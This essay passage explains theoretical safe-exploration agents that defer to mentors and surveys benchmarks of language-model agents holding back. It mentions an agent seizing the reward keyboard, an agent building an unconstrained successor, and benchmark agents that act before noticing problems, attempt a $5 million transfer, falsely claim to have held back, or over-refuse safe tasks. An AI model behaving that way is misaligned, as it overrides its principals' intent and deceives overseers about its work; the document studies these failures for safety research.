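The value of 0.001 for c_E is also generous. If each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, as in Solomonoff induction, a c_E of 0.001 allows about ten bits to describe the event, little more than one typed character. If the event takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters, c_E is roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹ and 1 − β can be at most 8 × 10⁻³⁵. The event in Cohen's summary is "Everyone is probably about to be dead", and a program that recognises it would surely be much longer than 100 bits.

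To choose β, the designers need some idea of how complicated the catastrophe is, though they don't have to define it. No single β below 1 is enough for every event. The weights of all the models add up to one, so if there are infinitely many rivals, some will have weights too small for whatever β the designers choose.

### A slow fuse

The theorem covers only actions that complete the event immediately. Suppose lever C lights a fuse that destroys the machine 500 steps later, and E is the event that somebody acts after an explosion. Once the machine has exploded, any action completes E. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers, and the mentor is technically the one who causes E. The agent has therefore respected the precedent even though the machine has been destroyed.

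Pessimism protects only a little before that. In the rival world, rewards stop at the explosion. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than 500 steps away make up at most 0.7% of a policy's value, so the agent might still light the fuse if doing so earned 1% more in the meantime.

Cohen points out that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause an explosion" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the agent pulls C. The theorem covers it if a program can check for it within the budget. But that check involves predicting the future, so it may be far harder than noticing that a machine has exploded.

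Cohen and Hutter prove one related result that doesn't depend on timing. With the same probability as before, causing E is never useful to the agent as a means to more reward, because in the rival world no reward follows E. The agent wouldn't blow up the machine on purpose, though it might accept an explosion as a side effect.

### Matching the mentor and moving away from it

Cohen and Hutter also need to show that their agent is useful, since a program that always did nothing would respect precedent too. They prove that, with probability one, the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both on the agent's lists.

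Over time, every model the agent keeps comes to predict the consequences of the agent's usual behaviour correctly. If the mentor still seemed to be doing better, the agent would keep deferring and see what the mentor's actions lead to. It would then either learn to do as well or find that it had overestimated the mentor.

These results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how long the agent takes to approach it. The comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already broken the machine counts as a success, like the agent that has landed in Hell.

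Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as it grew more pessimistic, and found a simple example where it doesn't. At each step, either the agent or the mentor chooses heads or tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75.

In the limit, the agent's value must be at least 0.75 at every step. If it chooses tails now and strictly alternates from then on, its plain average reward is 0.75, but its discounted value is lower because the low reward comes first and earlier rewards get more weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about 0.7487. To reach 0.75, the agent has to follow tails with slightly more heads than tails. Its long-run share of heads is therefore above one half, however close β is to 1.

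Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one that slightly favours heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the coin was biased, but with the agent involved, the observer is certain to reach that confidence eventually.

This is harmless, and we might be glad the agent notices that heads pays more. But the observer becoming 99% sure is also an unprecedented event that's easy to check by counting heads. According to the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't cause it. Since the event is certain to happen, the mentor must almost certainly cause it, by flipping a coin exactly as usual after the agent's choices have shifted the count. An outcome the mentor would rarely have produced alone becomes inevitable when the two share control. Designers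 who trust a mentor never to cause a catastrophe therefore also have to trust it in situations the agent has created.

### Good news is also unprecedented

The proof does not depend on E being bad. The first cure for a disease and the first engineered plague are both unprecedented, and for each there is a rival world in which reward stops forever after it happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to avoid the plague, and the cure is no harder to describe, it leaves the cure to the mentor too. One reader of Cohen's summary called the agent an odd sort of conservative because even extreme circumstances cannot lead it to take extreme action.

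Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform some human mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns.

That seems plausible for a 99% pessimistic agent, but the earlier example needed 99.99999%. By the same reasoning, we could count on that agent to exploit a pattern only if the chance of coincidence was below one in ten million, and few findings in medicine are that certain. Cohen admits in his summary that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett also found in experiments in 2003 that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

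A lower β might be enough to prevent one important kind of failure. Suppose people type in the agent's rewards. The agent might have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied these people are, and another in which it depends on which keys somebody presses. Under the second model, the best plan is to seize the keyboard. But if the first model has a weight of 6%, an agent with β at 0.95 must include it when computing a plan's worst-case value. Seizing the keyboard would make the people unhappy, so that plan's worst-case value is low. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument, and warn that we should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

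### Truth, computing power and an available mentor

If the true world isn't on the agent's list, w(μ) is zero and the guarantee disappears. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by putting every computable world on the list, but nobody could run the resulting agent. With a shorter list, the agent is easier to run but more likely to leave out the truth. (Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by proving safety guarantees for agents that hold no Bayesian beliefs.)

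Even with a short list, planning takes a great deal of computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent by considering every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. On a machine with three levers, two possible payouts and a lamp that never changes colour, each step has six possible combinations of lever and payout, so the algorithm must consider about 10³⁵⁷ futures.

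Cohen suggests an approximation that needs less computation, in which an adversary looks at the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the plan turns out badly. He warns that the safety results might not hold for approximations like this.

The protection also ends once the mentor has caused the event. If the mentor pulls C under a red lamp and a coin comes out, the rival world predicted the wrong reward, so its weight drops to zero. The agent can then pull C under a red lamp at any time. A narrower event, such as "somebody pulls C under a red lamp when the machine is hot", is still unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe and so has a smaller c_E. If the mentor is a surgeon who performs a risky operation once, in ideal conditions, that could weaken the protection against the agent performing it in worse ones.

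The mentor also has to be available, and Liaw and Plaut point out that a capable one can be costly, or impractical for systems in wide use. Cohen and Hutter's agent does require less of its mentor than some alternatives. A supervisor who steps in to stop a machine has to recognise a dangerous plan while the machine is carrying it out. The mentor here only has to avoid carrying out such plans, which is easier when they are too complicated to carry out by accident.

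### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, a newer agent from April 2026, considers its average reward instead of the worst case. It averages over every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's models include rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. This makes the agent cautious after it has earned nearly 1 for a long time, because under its models a novel scheme could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal.

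Before each step, the agent calculates the highest average value it could get. If this is −1 or less, a mentor acts instead. If there is a probability p that every reward from now on will be −L, the agent's value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L at 1,999, a one-in-1,000 chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent hand over control.

The safety proof again uses rival worlds, but it doesn't start from the true one. Every program that fits the history has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and pays −L forever afterwards. The twin is longer by K(E) + C bits, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is an unknown constant. Together, the twins hold at least a fixed fraction of the total weight. If

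L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then any action that completes E for the first time has a value of −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never causes E before a mentor does.

This guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on w(μ). The twins come from all the programs that fit the history, so they keep their share of the weight even if the true environment has very little. The agent's performance, however, depends on the true environment having positive weight and on real rewards never being negative.

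Golden Handcuffs also extends the protection beyond the first time a mentor causes an event. If the agent causes E for the nth time, then

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C)

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent can't cause E itself until mentors have caused it 36 times. So one lucky operation by a surgeon wouldn't remove the protection.

### What the handcuffs cost

The agent in Golden Handcuffs can have several mentors, and its performance guarantee is relative to the best of those it consults often enough. It has to keep trying mentors to learn from them. At step t, it starts a trial with probability t^(−1/3), and the chosen mentor then controls the agent for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has about a 1% chance of starting a trial at the millionth step, and each trial lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still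 choose roughly 70% of the actions at that point. Over the first trillion steps, trials take up at most about 7% of the steps.

The agent also defers whenever its value falls to −1 or less. The expected number of such steps over its whole lifetime is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / w(μ))

If L is a million, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and w(μ) is 0.01, the bound is about 460 million steps. That is a lot of help from the mentor, but the bound is finite, and Cohen and Hutter couldn't give a finite bound for their agent.

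The squared shortfall in value between the agent and the best mentor, summed over T steps, provably grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. However, the bound also grows with the square of L. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With a single mentor and the same values as before, that takes about 10⁴⁰ steps. An L of a million covers only events for which K(E) + C is less than about 20 bits. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits, L would have to be about 10³⁰.

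These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might learn much faster. Nobody can check this directly, because no program can calculate the agent's average over all computable environments. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a version restricted to programs with a time limit, but that version is still far too slow to be practical. Golden Handcuffs suggests that neural networks might approximate its agent, and calls for experiments to find out whether it can be both safe and useful.

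The Golden Handcuffs agent also avoids good novelties along with bad ones. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, a large enough L prevents the agent from achieving it. Golden Handcuffs suggests adding more adventurous mentors and formally verifying that they are safe. But it acknowledges that even a safe mentor must start from whatever situation the agent or another mentor has left behind, as in the coin-flip example.

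The paper's last concern is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one. If a short program could recognise when a successor is being built, a large enough L would prevent the agent from being the first to build one, but nobody has written such a program.

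## Asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

The agents in the previous section defer to a mentor when their models of the world make acting look too risky, but nobody can run those models at a useful scale. A simpler agent could ask for help whenever its situation is unlike any the mentor has already handled. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues work out when such an agent can be nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. Instead of modeling the world, their agent relies on a measure of how similar two situations are and some prior knowledge of what kind of policy the mentor follows.

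### Chances that multiply

In each round the agent sees an input, such as a patient's chart, and either chooses an action or asks. If it asks, the mentor names the action they would take and the agent takes it. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t.

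For a 99% chance of getting through a million rounds, the average risk per round has to be about one in 100 million.

Learning theory usually aims for an average loss per round that shrinks to zero, but that goal is far too weak here. Suppose the average risk per round is 1/√T, which shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Over a million rounds, the average risk is one in a thousand per round, and the chance of getting through them all is less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's, and want this difference to approach zero as runs get longer.

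The agent never sees the chance that something will go wrong, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. After a safe round, we know that nothing went wrong, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion.

### Using an answer nearby

No agent can ask about every input, so it has to reuse answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over to similar inputs, which they call *local generalization*. With m(x) as the mentor's action for input x, and d(x, x′) as the distance between two inputs, the assumption is

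|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

If the agent faces x and does what the mentor would do for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. This is similar to the smoothness assumption about doses and survival, but it only limits the risk of applying the mentor's advice for one input to a nearby one. It sets no limit on how dangerous an action can be if the mentor never recommends it.

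In a 2025 sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that recorded only size. They answer that a better description would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but somebody has to know about the jump before the distances can reflect it.

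### Ten thousand independent guesses

Similarity alone doesn't make rare questions safe. Suppose the lever machine has just two levers, and its lamp can take any shade from green (0) to red (1), chosen at random in each round. Divide the range of shades into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one lever is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and a coin toss has decided which. The danger is zero at the edges of a section and rises to one in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies local generalization with L equal to 1.

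The danger disappears at every edge, so the safe lever can change from one section to the next without violating the assumption. You therefore can't use an answer about one section to work out which lever is safe in another.

The mentor knows the safe lever for every shade and never causes a catastrophe. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and about 900,000 rounds fall in them. The agent can only guess in those rounds, so it pulls the wrong lever about 450,000 times, and each wrong pull carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e to the power of −11.25, or one in 77,000.

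Each of those 9,000 sections repeats the problem of lever C, so no method of analysing the answers can help.

The construction needs the right number of sections. With only 500, the agent could ask once in each and never make another mistake. With a million, the wrong lever would carry a risk of at most one in two million, and even an agent that was always wrong would have a 60% chance of finishing without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues choose a number between the number of questions and the number of rounds. They can always do this if the share of rounds with a question goes to zero as the run gets longer. The worst-case regret then approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and the entire sequence of inputs in advance.

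This is a worst-case result, and no real road or hospital is arranged this way. But it means that an agent relying on similarity and occasional questions also needs some further assumption.

### A mentor whose policy can be learned

The missing assumption is a limit on how the mentor's policy can vary. In the construction, the policy can switch levers in any section. Suppose instead we know that the mentor pulls A for every shade below some threshold and B for every shade above it. If the mentor answers "A" at 0.6, we then know the answer is A for every shade below 0.6 too, and 20 well-chosen questions can locate the threshold to within about one millionth.

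Theorists measure how hard a class of policies is to learn by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. Threshold policies have a VC dimension of one. For any single shade, some threshold policy gives A and another gives B, but no threshold policy gives B at a lower shade and A at a higher one. In the construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

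A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are spread out, meaning that the chance that an input lands in any region is at most a fixed multiple of that region's share of the input space. Without that condition, an adversary could keep choosing shades in the gap where the agent is still unsure about the threshold. For inputs chosen by an adversary, Plaut and colleagues require a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is a stricter condition, and even threshold policies fail it because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

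The agent has to know the policy class in advance, and the class has to include the mentor's policy. This requirement is milder than the Bayesian agent's, whose list of possible worlds must include the true one, because a doctor's habits may be easier to describe than the diseases they treat. But it is still an assumption about inputs nobody has asked about, and the mentor's answers can refute it but can't confirm it.

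A learnable class isn't enough by itself either. If advice didn't carry over at all, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to learn without making a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. In the threshold example, the agent still has to guess within a small range of shades after 20 questions.

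### The algorithm

The agent combines a learner with a check. The learner starts with a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each one equal weight. On randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. On the other rounds, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and proposes that policy's action. The learner is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm.

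The check then searches the stored answers for an input within a set distance of the current one where the mentor chose the proposed action. If it finds one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.

Suppose the distance limit is 0.03 and the learner proposes A at a shade of 0.42. A stored answer of "A" at 0.40 is close enough, so the agent pulls A. If the only nearby answer is "B" at 0.41, the agent asks, even though the input is familiar, because the mentor has not approved A in a similar situation.

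The learner limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The check limits the harm from each departure. The mentor chose the same action on a nearby input, so the added risk is at most L times the distance limit. Multiplying the number of departures by the largest possible harm from each gives a bound on the regret.

The agent doesn't need to know L. It also never uses the chances of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The guarantee therefore covers one run of the algorithm for every set of dangers that satisfies local generalization, including dangers nobody has thought of.

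### A million rounds

A small number ε controls how the agent trades questions for safety. Let n be the number of dimensions of the input, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe one. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about Tε mistakes, each costing at most ε^(1/n), and asks about √(T/ε) questions at random. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

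questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

In one dimension, with a million rounds, ε is one in 10,000. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most one in 10,000, so its total regret is at most about 0.01. It asks for help at random in 10% of rounds, or 100,000 times.

In ten dimensions, ε is about one in 500,000. The agent makes only about two mistakes, but each can add a risk of 0.27, because the distance limit is now 0.27. The regret is about 0.52, and the agent asks for help in 72% of rounds, or 720,000 times.

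| Dimensions | Regret over a million rounds | Questions | Rounds needed for a regret of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10⁴² |
| 48 | 0.87 | 930,000 | 10¹⁹⁴ |

The last row uses the number of variables that described each patient in the AI Clinician study. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, a regret of 0.87 means the agent is guaranteed a 13% chance of avoiding one.

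The figures get worse with more dimensions because similar inputs become rare. If we divide each dimension into ten intervals, the mentor's answers have ten cells to cover in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions.

Large constants weaken the bound on questions further. One factor is the greatest distance between inputs, raised to the power of n, which is 100,000 for a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The bound is therefore far above a million and doesn't rule out a question in every round.

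These are upper limits, and an agent whose inputs mostly resemble one another might ask for help much less often. For images, medical charts or text, though, following the theorem means little more than letting the mentor decide nearly everything. A short list of the features that matter would help here, as it would with the smoothness bounds for patients.

### Irreversible moves

The first paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't count the harm an agent does by getting itself into worse situations. In the follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues let actions change the state. Some actions can't be undone, nobody resets the agent, and it has to earn reward as well as stay safe.

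Regret here is the difference in total reward between two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. Suppose the mentor goes to Heaven on the first move and the agent goes to Hell. If each round in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each round in Hell gives 0, the agent earns 1 less than the mentor in every round after the first, so its regret over T rounds is T − 1.

The algorithm is much the same as before, with a learner and a check. The main advance is a proof that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. It assumes that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The catastrophe guarantee covers every permitted set of chances at once, so Plaut and colleagues can apply it to chances they build from these probabilities. This shows that the agent's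 states stay distributed much like the mentor's, and it gives

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × regret in the catastrophe problem

where the regret on the right adds up the extra risk from each round. If that total goes to zero, the average loss of reward per round does too.

The regret in reward and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds with rewards of at most 1, each is about 32,000 in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. A regret of 32,000 is a loss of about 3% of the reward, which could come from doing slightly worse in every round or from a 3% chance of going to Hell on the first move.

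Earlier guarantees of this kind, including the one in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, which is closer to medicine, where no two patients are identical.

Their agent begins with no data, and they expect that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. This would be a sensible use for a log. If the doctors in a hospital's records are good enough to serve as mentors, the agent could learn from their recorded decisions and ask only about patients unlike any in the records.

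All of this requires the agent to measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare that to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### What language-model agents do

Language-model agents use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. They usually have no separate check for unfamiliar inputs, so the model itself has to detect when it should stop and ask for help.

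*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should do one task and hold back on the other. For example, one instruction asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the version where the agent should hold back, the document's own data give the year as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

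An agent passes the altered version if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. When the task involves changing something, such as deleting a file, the agent must also not have made the change. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random would get at most 25% right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

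They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, and their refusal rates barely differed. They did worst on conflicting evidence, where they got 28% of pairs right, and best on missing tools, where they got 67%.

In some failures, the agent acted before noticing a problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6%), an agent took the critical action or delivered the result, then claimed to have held back. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

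Better detection wouldn't have prevented all of these failures. In the scenarios where the warning sign appeared partway through the task, 74% of the failing agents had already received it from a tool and continued anyway. In an algorithm like Plaut and colleagues', the check can overrule whatever the learner proposes, so the decision to continue isn't left to the learner.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and stronger models have come out since. They also counted refusals and questions together, so their results don't show how often agents ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted questions separately and used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In 48 tasks, the researchers made the goal, the background information or the rules ambiguous or missing. Agents asked a question in only about 9–11% of these runs with three of the four software frameworks for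 running the models, and in 27% with the fourth.

When Huang and colleagues left out the rules, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but followed the unstated rules in just 4.7% of runs. When agents could read the rules, they followed them in 98.7% of runs. A mentor can supply a missing rule only if the agent asks.

Asking agents how confident they are doesn't yet solve the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' reported confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

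A check outside the model looks more promising. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, each missing something essential, and 24 safe ones. With instructions to pause when necessary, GPT-4o blocked 83% of the hazardous actions but carried out only one of the 24 safe tasks. With a separate program that inspected each tool call before it ran, it blocked 90% and carried out 22. The program uses rules that people write for each tool to check for missing information, unconfirmed results and missing approval. It would miss a danger that none of those rules covers, whereas a check based on similarity would stop at anything sufficiently new.

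### What the mentor has to be

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an answer always arrives before the agent has to act. If each round lasts one second, an agent that asks 100,000 questions in a million rounds would need an answer every ten seconds on average, day and night, for about 12 days. A surgeon standing next to an AI system might have time to answer, but the backup driver in a car heading for an obstacle may not, unless they are already watching the road.

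The mentor also has to be safe, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor is reckless, an agent with zero regret is just as reckless. Even a mentor whose risk is one in ten million per round has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

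That standard matters most on the strange cases the agent passes on, but it is also hardest to meet there because those cases may be new to the mentor too. A doctor with an excellent record on ordinary patients could do much worse on the patients an AI system sends her. The mentor could also get out of practice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, which argued that people lose the skill and attention needed to catch errors once a machine does the routine work. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help less often over time, so its mentor would get less practice just as the remaining questions became more unusual. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes that the mentor's policy never changes.

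As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because one safe answer is enough. If a machine has 1,000 levers, the mentor can say "pull the first one" without knowing which others would jam it.

The drawback is that the agent aims only to match its mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* can eventually earn the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. If the mentor would never take the best action, that agent has no safe way to discover it either.
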